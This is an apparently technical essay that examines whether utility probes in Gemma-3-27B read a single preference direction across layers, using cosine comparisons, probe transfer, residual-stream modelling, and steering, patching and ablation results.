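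The gap between weights and patterns can be large in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from models that were reasoning step by step and pasted them into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained 150 probes to predict which of these activations would lead to the correct answer, covering 25 kinds of problem and three layers each of the small open-weight models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. The patterns were almost identical to the difference between the average successful and the average unsuccessful activation, with a median cosine of 0.99.

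The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of each probe was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen when they compared weights, but 0.99 when they compared patterns.

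These probes classify reasoning states and do not predict utilities, so the figures can't be applied to Gemma. But they suggest that two probes whose weights have a cosine of 0.5 or 0.8 could have patterns that agree much more closely. If so, the published cosines understate how stable the representation is.

Patterns also have the drawback that they include features that merely accompany utility, because they record every way in which the activations vary with it. Mathematics problems have high utility for Gemma, so activations that encode "this is a mathematics problem" would be part of the utility pattern at any layer that represents the topic. Similar patterns at layers 30 and 50 would show that utility and its correlates affect both layers in the same way, but would not separate the effect of value from that of topic.

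### Low cosines between personas

Gilg and colleagues also compared probes for seven personas, including the ordinary assistant, all at layer 32. The cosine between two personas' preference vectors averages 0.09. The highest, 0.31, is between the strategist, who seeks influence and control, and the mathematician. The vector for the slacker, who avoids effort, is nearly at right angles to all the others. These low cosines might seem to be evidence of several representations, if high cosines between layers are evidence of one.

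Gilg and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that neural networks have far more parameters than they need, so many different sets of weights can encode the same direction in activation space. Two probes with a cosine near zero could therefore be reading equivalent features, once we allow for how the activations vary. The researchers treat the probes' behaviour as the evidence that matters. A probe trained on one persona predicts another persona's preferences better than the overlap between the two sets of preferences would explain.

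The argument is sound, although the excess of parameters that matters most is in the probe, which has more weights than training tasks. If two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ read the same activations, the correlation between their outputs is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The correlation between two probes' outputs is a cosine in which each direction is weighted by the activations' variance along it. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 9 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of zero, but their outputs have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8, because both probes give the same weight to the entry that varies more.

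By the same formula, if a layer's own probe is the best possible linear predictor, a probe from another layer has a correlation with utility equal to that of the layer's own probe times the correlation between the two probes' outputs. If the activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between outputs would equal the ordinary cosine between the probes. A probe with a cosine of 0.5 to the layer's own would then have half its correlation with utility, about 0.4 instead of about 0.8. In the late block, however, transferred probes score close to the values on the diagonal. The probes there evidently behave much more alike than their raw cosines suggest, and the differences between their weights have little effect on their predictions.

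It is consistent to treat high and low cosines differently, because a high cosine in 5,376 dimensions is very unlikely to arise by chance, while a low one has many possible causes. Also, probes for different personas have to predict different utilities because the personas have different preferences, while probes at different layers all predict the same utilities.

The same argument applies to comparisons between layers. If low cosines between personas don't show that their representations differ, then near-zero cosines between early and late layers don't show it either. And if behaviour is the substantive evidence for personas, it should be for layers too. In that case, the main evidence for a shared axis in Gemma is the transfer grid, and the cosine grid is secondary.

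### What the transfer grid can show

Neuroscientists run much the same test across time instead of depth, training a decoder on brain activity at one moment and testing it at every other moment. They call this temporal generalisation, which *An early effect of the parafoveal preview on post-saccadic processing* attributes to King and Dehaene (2014). According to *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory*, a stable code produces a rectangle of successful decoding in the resulting grid, because a decoder trained at one moment also works at others. A code that keeps changing produces success only along the diagonal, where the training and testing moments are the same.

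Gemma's grid combines these shapes. Probes decode utility to some degree along the whole diagonal, but they transfer strongly only within a square that begins at layer 26. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* describes how to quantify such a result by comparing how long each decoder keeps working with how long decoding is possible at all. In Gemma, with layers in place of time, a probe from the late block works well across about 34 layers, and some probe can predict utility at every sampled depth from layer 2 to layer 59, a span of 58 layers. By this rough measure, the readout is stable for a little under 60% of the depth over which utility is decodable.

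In neuroscience, *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* takes failure to transfer between two moments, where each decoder works at its own moment but not at the other's, as a sign that significantly different populations of neurons are active at those moments. This doesn't necessarily follow. In a brain or a language model, decoders can also fail to transfer because unrelated activity changes while the signal stays where it is, as in the example with layers (v + 3n, n) and (v, n).

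We can infer more from successful transfer in a brain than in Gemma. A pattern of electrical activity lasts only as long as neurons keep producing it, so a decoder that works for a whole second is evidence that something is sustaining the pattern. In Gemma, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so we should expect some transfer between late layers for almost any feature.

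Gilg and colleagues score transfer by correlation, which doesn't change if all the predictions double or rise by the same amount. A probe trained at layer 30 could therefore have an excellent correlation at layer 50 while giving the same tasks scores twice as large. Good transfer shows that the probe still places tasks in roughly the right order and at roughly the right relative distances, but a score of 2 may not mean the same thing at both layers. A developer who set an alarm threshold at one layer would have to check it again at the other.

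A more serious limitation is that the transfer test appears to use held-out tasks on topics that were in the probe's training data. If Gemma encodes topic and harmfulness along fixed directions from layer 26 onwards, probes in the late block could transfer well even if the model represented value differently at every layer or not at all.

At layer 32, the probe does not depend on topics alone, since its accuracy falls only slightly on a topic it has never seen. But that test trains and evaluates the probe at the same layer, so it doesn't show whether the part of the signal that generalises to new topics also transfers between layers. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector at layer 32 and trained new probes on what remained, those probes predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe can therefore do well on familiar topics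 without the direction that generalises, and we can't tell from the current transfer grid how much of the late block's agreement comes from that direction.

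## Would any feature look shared because layers pass information forward?

Probes in Gemma's late block are roughly interchangeable, but this may only be because residual networks carry information forward from layer to layer. If the layers around 26 wrote a task's value into the residual stream and later layers didn't change it, a probe trained at layer 30 would still work at layer 50. The same would be true of the task's length, language or topic.

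### A signal written once

Suppose that layer 26 writes a task's value v along a direction w, that v has a variance of 1, and that no later layer uses or renews it. Later layers keep writing to the stream for other reasons, and some of what they write falls along w by accident. Suppose each layer adds noise there with a variance of 0.02, independent of v and of the noise from other layers. Independent variances add up, so after n layers the reading along w has a variance of 1 + 0.02n. Its correlation with the original value is

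r = 1/√(1 + 0.02n)

After 10 layers, r is 0.91. After 30 layers, the noise has a total variance of 0.6, so r is 1/√1.6, or 0.79. A probe would still account for more than 60% of the variation in the value, even though no layer had updated it for half the network.

Gemma's accuracy declines in a broadly similar way after its peak, but the figure of 0.02 is invented, so the example illustrates only the shape of the decline. Gilg and colleagues find that the preference direction becomes more concentrated over the first half of the network and does not appear at any single layer. Many layers must therefore contribute to it, which the example leaves out. The example also ignores that a probe trained on each layer can subtract noise that shows up elsewhere in the stream, so it better describes a probe trained on an earlier layer and applied to later ones.

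Active maintenance would produce a different curve. Suppose each layer removes a tenth of the accumulated error before adding its own noise, perhaps because attention re-estimates the value from the task's tokens. The variance of the error then settles at 0.02/(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.105, and r levels off at 0.95. In Gemma, accuracy stays on a plateau from about layer 26 to layer 35 and then falls slowly. Such a curve would result if layers supplied or corrected the value until about layer 35 and then stopped, but other mixtures of new information and noise would also produce it.

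### How similar addition makes the layers

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate how similar layers would be if each one added something entirely new. In their idealised network, all updates have the same covariance and no two are correlated. They compare layers using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same texts. Layer m contains everything in layer l plus m − l further updates, and the score for the two layers is l/m.

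For Gemma, this ratio is 0.12 for layers 2 and 17, 0.49 for layers 29 and 59, 0.91 for layers 29 and 32, and 0.10 for layers 5 and 50. The cosines between Gemma's preference vectors follow much the same pattern, including the minimum of 0.5 in the late block. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the ratio describes similarity between whole sets of activations, while the cosines compare probe weights. Still, a coherent late block can appear in a network whose layers do not coordinate. Simple addition does not produce the boundary between Gemma's two groups of vectors, however, because l/m changes smoothly with depth.

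Gahtan and colleagues combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth. It equals the number of layers, L, if no two layers resemble each other, and 1 if all of them are identical. For the idealised network it is 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 however deep the network is. They measured 16 real models on 10,000 passages of text. Fifteen had an effective depth 20% to 44% below the idealised figure, largely because the updates from different layers are correlated. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, a smaller relative of the model that Gilg and colleagues studied. Its effective depth was 17.6% above the idealised figure, but fell below that figure once Gahtan and colleagues controlled for very large activations at the first token.

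They warn that a low effective depth does not mean the layers do nothing. Their similarity score also ignores rotation. If layer 40 rotated the whole space by 90 degrees, the texts would keep the same arrangement and the score would stay at 1, but a probe trained on layer 39 would fail on layer 40. Accumulation therefore explains why information survives, but Gemma's transfer results also require that it stay readable with the same probe weights.

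Direction is also likely to survive if the later layers add little to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each layer's contribution relative to the size of the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays small until the last few layers. A small addition cannot turn a large vector far, so the stream as a whole must change direction slowly in those layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) finds strong continuity from layer to layer even in the individual entries of the activation vector, which have no special meaning.

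### A growing stream

Most current models rescale the stream's vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that this makes the layer's computation depend much more on the vector's direction than on its length. A feature's effect on a later layer depends on its share of the vector, which shrinks if the vector grows while the feature stays the same size.

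*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the vector passed from layer to layer grows in length by a factor of 1.077 per layer in Gemma-2-2B, 1.111 in GPT-2 small and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B-Base. At the Gemma-2-2B rate, 30 layers would make the vector 1.077³⁰, or about 9.3, times as long. A value signal that stayed the same size would fall from 10% of the vector's length at layer 26 to about 1% at layer 56. Each layer would have to enlarge the signal by 7.7% to keep its share at 10%.

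The probe could be accurate at layer 56 even if the value has almost disappeared from what that layer receives, because correlation ignores scale and the probe is applied before the stream is rescaled. Researchers could detect this fading by applying one fixed probe at every layer and comparing the spread of its scores across tasks. The spread due to value would stay constant if no layer strengthened the signal, but would grow with the stream if the layers strengthened it enough to maintain its share.

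For the stream to keep growing at a constant rate, later layers must write larger updates, so the noise those updates add along w probably grows too. The table gives the correlation between the original value and the reading along w under four sets of assumptions. In the two rows with growing noise, the standard deviation of the noise rises by 7.7% per layer.

| Layers after the value enters the stream | 10 | 20 | 30 |
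|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, variance 0.02 per layer | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Growing noise, starting at variance 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Growing noise, starting at variance 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Constant noise of 0.02, with a tenth of the error removed at each layer | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If noise grows from layer to layer, a signal that no layer renews can last 30 layers only if later layers write very little along its direction at first. This is possible in a space of 5,376 dimensions, because an update spread evenly over them would put less than a five-thousandth of its variance on any one direction. Real updates are not spread evenly, so the architecture alone does not guarantee that a signal will last without renewal, though this is a plausible explanation of Gemma's slow decline.

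How fast the stream grows with depth depends on where the model applies rescaling. *Peri-LN* (2025) finds that rescaling only a layer's input can let the stream grow exponentially. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that if the model also rescales each layer's output, the magnitude grows at most linearly with depth. Growth in direct proportion to depth would only about double the vector's length between layers 26 and 56, and a constant signal would keep nearly half its share. The growth rate in Gemma-3-27B therefore has to be measured in that model.

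### Directions that turn with depth

The carry-forward explanation holds only if a feature keeps the direction in which a layer first wrote it. But in many models, the direction that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it changes a lot from layer to layer.

A network's computation doesn't tie a concept to a particular direction. Suppose an engineer applied the same rotation R to every activation vector x in the residual stream and changed every weight matrix W that reads from the stream to WR⁻¹. Each layer would then compute WR⁻¹Rx, which equals Wx. With matching changes to the matrices that write to the stream, the model's output would stay the same. (The rescaling step can multiply each entry by its own factor, but the engineer can move these factors into the weights first.) Researchers describe this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

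*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) demonstrates this freedom in small, 12-layer GPT-2-style models. Oskin trained two of them from different random starting points and aligned them by the directions that the last step uses to predict words. After alignment, their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, as they would be in unrelated spaces. When he chose a random set of axes before training, the model used them for its intermediate work with no loss of quality. Only the directions used to predict words had a fixed role.

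This freedom applies to the network as a whole. A single layer can turn a feature only by adding a vector to the stream, which otherwise passes through unchanged. To turn a component by an angle θ and keep its length, the layer has to add a vector 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the component. For a turn of 29 degrees, the added vector is half as long as the component.

Oskin found that the whole set of concept directions rotated by roughly 29 degrees per layer, almost as a rigid body. He estimated each rotation from ordinary token activations, without using the concepts, and it predicted the concepts' positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when he assumed no movement. A rigid turn preserves every relation between concepts, so the similarity score that Gahtan and colleagues use would not detect that the encoding is specific to each layer. But a probe trained on one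 layer would be almost useless three layers later if the turns were in the same plane, because they would add up to 87 degrees.

These models have only 125 million parameters, and a deeper network could rotate less per layer. The same total rotation spread over Gemma's 62 layers would be about 5 degrees per layer. Two probes three layers apart would then have a cosine of about 0.96, well within the range for neighbouring vectors in Gemma's late block. Oskin also finds that the last few layers mostly add the answer as new content and carry the earlier content forward alongside it, rather than producing the answer by rotating the earlier content towards the word-prediction directions. A task's value could persist in the same way while Gemma's last layers prepare a response.

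Two linked papers by one independent researcher provide evidence from a wider range of models. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tracks how well a model separates sentences that express a concept from sentences that don't. He divides the distance between the two groups' average activations by the spread within the groups, and plots the result against depth. The curve often has several peaks, so a concept tends to form in stages rather than at a single layer. A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers around one peak, bounded by the low points on either side. Together, the zones cover the whole network.

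Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measures how far the direction between the two averages turns inside each zone. It covers 493 combinations of 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation and certainty, with 29 models. The cosine between the directions at a zone's first and last layers averages 0.285. It is below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%.

Sampling error alone can't explain a figure this low. When Henry split the sentences for a concept in half and estimated the direction twice at the same layer, the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970 in seven models. He checked this at the peak, where the direction is clearest, so agreement may be lower at the start of a zone. In Gemma-2-2B, the only Gemma model in the check, the mean cosine was 0.760 even at the peak, which makes the rotation figures for that family less certain.

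Gemma's minimum cosine of 0.5 between late preference vectors is higher than Henry's mean of 0.285, but the two figures describe different stages. Henry's cosine compares the start of a zone, where the model may barely separate the concept, with the end, after the concept has formed. Gemma's late block begins where utility probes are already close to their best accuracy. Henry's mean also depends on how finely the procedure divides the network, since the direction can change more over a longer zone. The correlation between a zone's length and its cosine is −0.53.

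A low cosine also doesn't necessarily mean that the original signal is gone. Henry estimates the direction separately at each layer, so a rotation is a difference between two estimates. Suppose the two groups differ by a vector of length 1 at the start of a zone, and the layers in the zone keep that difference but add a perpendicular one about 3.4 times as long. The cosine between the first and last directions is then 1/√(1 + 3.4²), or about 0.28, even though the original difference is intact. A probe from the first layer could still work if the later layers added little noise along its direction. Layers can therefore carry a signal forward while its direction rotates in Henry's sense, and his cosines don't establish how well probes would transfer.

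The closest comparison with Gemma's late block is the change in direction just after a zone ends. Across the 598 zones that are followed by another layer, the cosine between the zone's final direction and the direction at the next layer averages 0.828. The average rises from 0.814 for a concept's first zone to 0.905 for its fourth, though the last figure comes from only 12 cases. If every step had a cosine of 0.828 and turned towards new dimensions, the cosine with the starting direction would fall to 0.57 after three steps and close to zero after thirty. The cosines between Gemma's vectors stay above both figures. This is weak evidence that its late block is more stable than a typical concept direction, because directions may turn most at the boundary between zones, and because Henry compares differences between averages while Gilg and colleagues compare probe weights.

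Henry does not measure whether a settled direction lasts until the output. In the companion paper, he reports that some models encode a concept redundantly, and its direction persists through all the layers after its zone, while in others the measurable signal is concentrated near the peak. Even if Gemma's preference direction persists, that could be the usual pattern for concepts in that model.

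### Dictionaries that span many layers

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to test persistence, by looking for individual features instead of testing one concept at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on activations from every layer of a model, so each feature had the same direction in every layer. They mainly used small open models from the Pythia family. Because the residual stream preserves information, they expected that once a feature became active at a token, it would stay active in later layers.

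For any one token, most features were usually active at a single layer, although over 10 million tokens a typical feature was active at many different layers. A feature might be active at layer 4 for one word and at layer 9 for another, but seldom at both for the same word. Variation within individual features made up 54% to 88% of all the variation in which layers were active, but the variation within a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's own total.

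The autoencoder's design may partly reconcile this result with carry-forward, which would seem to keep features active as long as they stay in the stream. The autoencoder can use only a fixed number of features for each vector, 32 in the main experiments, and it receives vectors rescaled to a standard size. If a signal stays the same size while the stream grows, it could drop out of the 32 strongest and still be easy for a probe to read. So the result probably depends more on how strong a feature is relative to the rest of the stream than on whether it is present.

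Features might also seem to disappear between layers because their directions rotate. Lawson and colleagues tested this by first converting each layer's activations with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that maps a layer into the final layer's coordinates. If rotation were the explanation, features should then have lasted across more layers. Activity for a single token did spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same. However, the tuned lens is trained to recover the model's word predictions, so it may not undo a rotation among directions that have little to do with the next word.

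A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes activations from several layers together. It gives each feature a single activation level for all the layers, but learns a separate direction for it at each layer instead of assuming a fixed one. It can therefore identify a feature whose direction changes between layers, and the angles between the directions measure the change. However, the single activation level doesn't show where in the network a feature becomes active. Lawson and colleagues gave up a similar design, which joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, for this reason. A crosscoder is also built to treat what it finds at different layers as one feature, so it is better suited to describing how a shared feature changes direction than to establishing that the feature is shared.

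The autoencoder results are a reason to doubt that Gemma's late block was inevitable, since individual features often fail to stay prominent from one layer to the next. But a utility probe is a weighted sum that can draw on many features at once, so its output could remain accurate even if the prominent features changed between layers.

### The missing comparison

Findings from other models lead to conflicting expectations for Gemma. Layers add to what earlier layers wrote, and late updates are small, which suggests that probes for almost anything should transfer well across the second half of the network. But concept directions also rotate from layer to layer, and dictionary features last for only a few layers, which suggests poor transfer. Which expectation is right depends on how fast Gemma's residual stream grows and changes direction.

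The closest evidence from a similar model concerns emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from each of the 46 layers of Gemma-2-27B. The arrangement of the vectors consolidated at layers 22 to 26 and was then nearly identical from layer 27 to layer 34. So the representation of emotions, like that of preference, settles near the middle of a Gemma model. But many emotions are themselves favourable or unfavourable, and the comparison covers only the relations between vectors, which would stay the same if the whole set rotated.

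To test whether any feature would look shared, researchers could train probes for non-evaluative properties, such as a task's length or language, using the same tasks, model and 20 layers, then repeat the cosine and transfer comparisons. Gilg and colleagues report these comparisons only for utilities. If probes for length also became interchangeable from layer 26 onwards, the late block would reflect how Gemma carries information in general, and would not be evidence that later layers maintain or use the value. If probes for length stopped transferring after a few layers while those for preference continued to work, ordinary carry-forward alone would not explain the difference.

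## At which layers does the direction affect the model's choices?

Probes from Gemma's late block can replace one another, but this doesn't show whether any layer uses the direction they read. Gilg and colleagues tested this while the model chose between two tasks by adding the preference vector to its activations, removing it, and copying activations from one run into another. Adding the vector gave almost complete control over the choice, but removing it changed almost nothing. Most of the layers where adding it worked come before the late block.

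### Steering the tokens of each task

Gilg and colleagues give Gemma a prompt that offers two tasks. As Gemma reads it, they add the preference vector to every token of one task and subtract it from every token of the other, at a single layer. They express the strength, c, as a fraction of the average length of the activation vectors at that layer. They count how often Gemma chooses the task that received +c, leaving out responses in which it chooses neither.

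At layer 23, that share rises from about 0.01 when c is −0.06 to about 0.99 when c is +0.06. The effect is about as large when one task is harmful and the other benign. The same vector also shifts choices when Gemma plays other characters. A random vector of the same length has no effect, so disturbing the activations is not enough to shift choices.

A strength of 6% is large for a single direction. An activation vector spread evenly over all of Gemma's dimensions would typically have only about 1.4% of its length along any one direction. Full-strength steering adds more than four times that, so it may push a task's tokens further along the preference direction than any real task would. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses a stricter test. It shifts the activations just far enough for the probe to give the reading that a different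 input would produce, then checks whether the model acts as it would on that input. The result at layer 23 shows that the vector can control choice, but not that a shift of natural size would change the choice as a different task would.

Steering only one of the two tasks has a similar but weaker effect. When both tasks are benign, subtracting the vector from one task controls the choice completely at high strengths, while adding it makes that task only slightly more likely to be chosen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already assigns a high value to most ordinary requests, so adding the vector can't raise that value much.

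The researchers chose layer 23 in a trial with 50 pairs and strengths up to 0.05, then ran the main test on 150 pairs sampled separately from the same pool. Two pairs appear in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contain at least one task from the trial. The researchers extended the range to 0.06 after seeing the results, so they describe the extension as exploratory. The overlap between the two sets can't explain an effect this large, although the figures at the two extremes may slightly overstate it.

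Gilg and colleagues repeated the steering experiment at 20 layers with a strength of 0.05, each time injecting the vector from the probe trained at that layer. The effect rises sharply from layer 17, peaks at layer 23 and collapses above layer 35. They describe layers 17 to 26 as the window in which the direction affects choice, though some effect apparently remains between layers 27 and 35.

The vector changes with the layer, so a weak effect at layer 10 could mean that the layer is too early for value to influence the choice, or that its probe gives a poor direction for steering. The decline at later layers is easier to interpret because the probes there are accurate and their vectors are similar.

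That decline depends on which tokens the researchers steer. Gemma produces its answer at the end of the prompt, so changing a task's tokens can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries the change to a later position. Once attention has copied the relevant information forward, changing the task's tokens no longer affects the answer. The layer where steering stops working therefore shows roughly where this transfer finishes, but the direction could still affect the choice at other positions in later layers.

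The paper describes adding the steering vector to the end-of-turn token in one appendix, but to the tasks' tokens in the main text. The main text must be right about the layer sweep, because raising one task while lowering the other requires separate tokens for each.

Even complete control over the choice doesn't prove that the vector represents value. A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested that the probe might detect which text the model is likely to focus on next, rather than how much the model values it. Gilg replied that the probe's training prompts each contain only one task. But steering might still work by making one of two tasks more prominent, and Gilg and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out every explanation based on salience.

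### The weaker effect in the earlier report

Gilg's earlier report also added the vector to one task and subtracted it from the other, but found a much smaller effect. Steering worked best when the vector's length was 3% of the typical activation length, which shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. Random directions shifted it by an average of −0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the effect was real.

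The earlier vector came from a probe at layer 31, eight layers after the peak that the later sweep found. Several other things also differed:

- The earlier test used 300 pairs in which the model chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time. Close decisions should be easier to shift, which makes the small effect more surprising. However, Gilg pooled the two orders of presentation, so some of these pairs were ones where Gemma always took the first task, and that habit might resist steering.
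- The strength at the peak was half the maximum in the later test. Gilg found that responses lost coherence beyond 5%, while the later paper puts the limit at about 6%.
- The earlier probe had more training tasks, read a different token and used activations rescaled so that every entry had the same variance.

We therefore can't attribute the whole difference to the layer. But the layer is a likely cause, because the effect still depended heavily on it in the later sweep, which kept the strength fixed.

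The earlier report also steered Gemma while it rated individual tasks. Steering the task's tokens did not noticeably change the ratings. Steering the token that opens the assistant's turn moved the ratings steadily in two of three answer formats, and steering during the answer gave nearly the same result. Ratings that had mostly been "bad" rose to between "neutral" and "good".

These results make sense if Gilg injected the vector at layer 31, though the report doesn't specify the layer. By that depth, later positions would mostly have finished drawing information from the task's tokens, while the tokens between the two turns could still influence the answer. The 17-point shift in choices would then be smaller than the effect at its peak in an earlier layer.

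### Copying the end-of-turn token

Activation patching tests what happens after information leaves the tasks' tokens. Gilg and colleagues took 100 tasks from across the range of utilities, formed all 4,950 pairs and showed each pair in both orders. They then copied the activations at the end-of-turn token from a run with one order into a run with the other. (They also copied the newline that follows, which has no effect by itself.)

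Copying all layers at once switched Gemma's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Copying one layer at a time, with 932 cases per layer, had almost no effect up to layer 24. The rate of switching rose between layers 25 and 27, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and dropped to near zero at layer 35.

Gilg and colleagues tentatively conclude that Gemma stores its choice at the end-of-turn token and that later computation reads it from there. A patch before layer 25 would fail because the choice has not yet reached the token, or because attention later overwrites the copied activations. A patch at layer 35 would fail because the positions that produce the answer have already read the choice. Together with the steering results, this suggests that value affects the choice through the tasks' tokens up to about layer 26, and that the choice then passes through the end-of-turn token by layer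 34.

A further experiment, based on 200 cases, varied the receiving prompt to test what the token carries. With the original tasks in the opposite order, Gemma switched about 84% of the time. With "Task A" and "Task B" renamed "Task 1" and "Task 2", it still switched about 75% of the time, so the signal carries more than which letter to print. With both tasks replaced by unrelated ones, the rate fell to about 31%.

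Gilg and colleagues infer that the token carries both the slot to choose and the identity of the preferred task. They attribute the 31% to the slot and the remaining 53 points to the task's identity. The claim about identity is questionable. Suppose Gemma prefers a story to a spreadsheet in both orders. A copied signal that meant "the task shown second" could make it switch, but one that meant "the story" couldn't, because it would favour the choice Gemma was already going to make. The fall to 31% shows that the copied signal works better when the original tasks are present, but the reason may be something other than identity, such as competition from the values of the new tasks.

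In either case, the copied activations represent a choice between two options, but the probe predicts the utility of a single task. Patching also can't isolate the effect of a single direction, so these results don't show that the preference vector affects the model's choice at layers 28 to 34.

### Comparing the ranges of layers

The ranges overlap only partly, and they come from different tokens and prompts.

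| Result in Gemma | Layers | Token position | Tasks in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer's own probe predicts utility | 2–59, best around 29–32 | End-of-turn token | One |
| Preference vectors have a cosine of at least 0.5 | 29–59 | End-of-turn token, and the role marker after it | One |
| Probes work at one another's layers | 26–59 | End of the user's message | One |
| Steering has its main effect | 17–26, peak at 23 | All tokens of both tasks | Two |
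| Patching switches more than half of choices | 28–34 | End-of-turn token | Two |

The main steering window overlaps with the block of interchangeable probes only at layer 26 and ends before layer 29, where the vectors become closely aligned. The strongest causal result is therefore about the vector from layer 23, and it supports a causal role for the late layers' shared axis only if the two are closely aligned.

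The steering results give some evidence, which the probe comparisons can't, that the direction has a consistent meaning across token positions, at least around layer 23. Researchers trained the probe at the end-of-turn token, but its vector also affects the model's choices when they add it to the tasks' tokens, which are at different positions in a different kind of prompt. A direction useful only for summarising a finished message would be unlikely to have this effect.

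Of the 34 layers in the late block, 25 come after the last layer at which changing the end-of-turn token affects the choice. Probes remain accurate in those 25 layers, but the information they detect there comes too late to affect which task Gemma picks. Later layers might still use it for something else, such as the tone of the response.

### Why a readable signal may have no effect

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe can decode a property that later layers never use, because information stays in the residual stream unless a layer removes it.

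Huang and Chang's *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives the clearest demonstration that a probe's accuracy at a layer doesn't show whether the information there affects the model's answer, though in a much simpler model, a 12-layer image model trained to count objects. The model divides a picture into patches and produces the final count from one extra token, CLS. In the last layers, a linear probe can read the total with more than 90% accuracy from any patch that contains an object, but copying in the activations of those patches from another picture doesn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes are much less accurate on the same patches, but copying in the activations of just one can change the answer.

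A probe can read the count from the image model's CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changes the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the token in the middle layers, which overrides the change. Gemma's end-of-turn token may behave the same way before layer 25. After layer 34, its activations resemble those of the image-patch tokens in the image model's last layers, which contain the answer but no longer pass it on.

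A signal can have no effect for reasons other than timing. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a trained classifier identifies a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, but steering at early layers does nothing. According to the paper, steering works only if the concept lines up with the directions the model uses to produce its output, which a classifier doesn't need. Gemma's early probes may be a similar case, since they predict utility at layers where steering has little effect.

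Other work finds that the layers best for reading a behaviour are usually good for steering it too. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) measured how far apart the activations with and without a behaviour are at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. Across three models, steering at the layer with the clearest separation achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. The three layers with the clearest separation together achieved 97%.

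This makes the gap in Gemma between the best layer for reading (32) and the best layer for steering (23) look unusual, but two details make the gap less important. Gilg and colleagues read and steered at different tokens, and the tasks' tokens naturally influence the choice at earlier layers than the tokens at the end of the message do. Also, the best layer for reading may be only slightly better than others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probe accuracy in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model varied little from three-eighths of the network's depth upwards, which would be layer 23 in Gemma-3-27B. Probes keep working until layer 59, while steering and patching both stop working around layer 35, and this contrast is more informative than the gap between the best layers.

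*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) proposes as a general rule that, in models that handle text, images and sound, steering works best where the information is already well encoded and enough layers remain to act on it. This rule is plausible for Gemma, but the paper's own test gives it little support. The rule predicted the best steering layer exactly in one model and missed by nine layers in another. In both models, the best-fitting minimum number of remaining layers was zero, so the requirement for remaining layers had no effect on the prediction.

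### Removing the direction

If Gemma's choices depend on the preference vector, removing the vector should change them. Gilg and colleagues removed the component of the activations along this vector, at every token in one or more layers, and asked the model to choose again. They ran each pair three times and compared the model's most common choice with its choice without the intervention.

After the direction that predicts preference was removed, Gemma still made the same choice in about 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer tested, including layer 23, where steering is strongest. In the same test with five random directions, agreement fell to between 75% and 96%.

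Gilg and colleagues offer two explanations. The one they consider simplest is that Gemma computes its choice from many directions, so it can still choose after losing one of them, while removing a random direction may interfere with some of those it uses. The weaker explanation is that removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter, whichever direction it is. The random controls are evidence against this, because each also removed just one direction and some changed a quarter of the choices.

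A direction can control a choice without being necessary for it. Suppose the residual stream holds five copies of each task's value along five different directions. A later layer adds up the copies, and the model picks the task with the higher total. If task A's value is higher than task B's by Δ, the totals differ by 5Δ. Ablating one direction leaves a difference of 4Δ, which has the same sign, so the model's choice never changes. But steering along that direction, by adding 3 to A's copy and subtracting 3 from B's, makes the difference 5Δ + 6. The model then picks A in most cases, except when B was better by more than 1.2.

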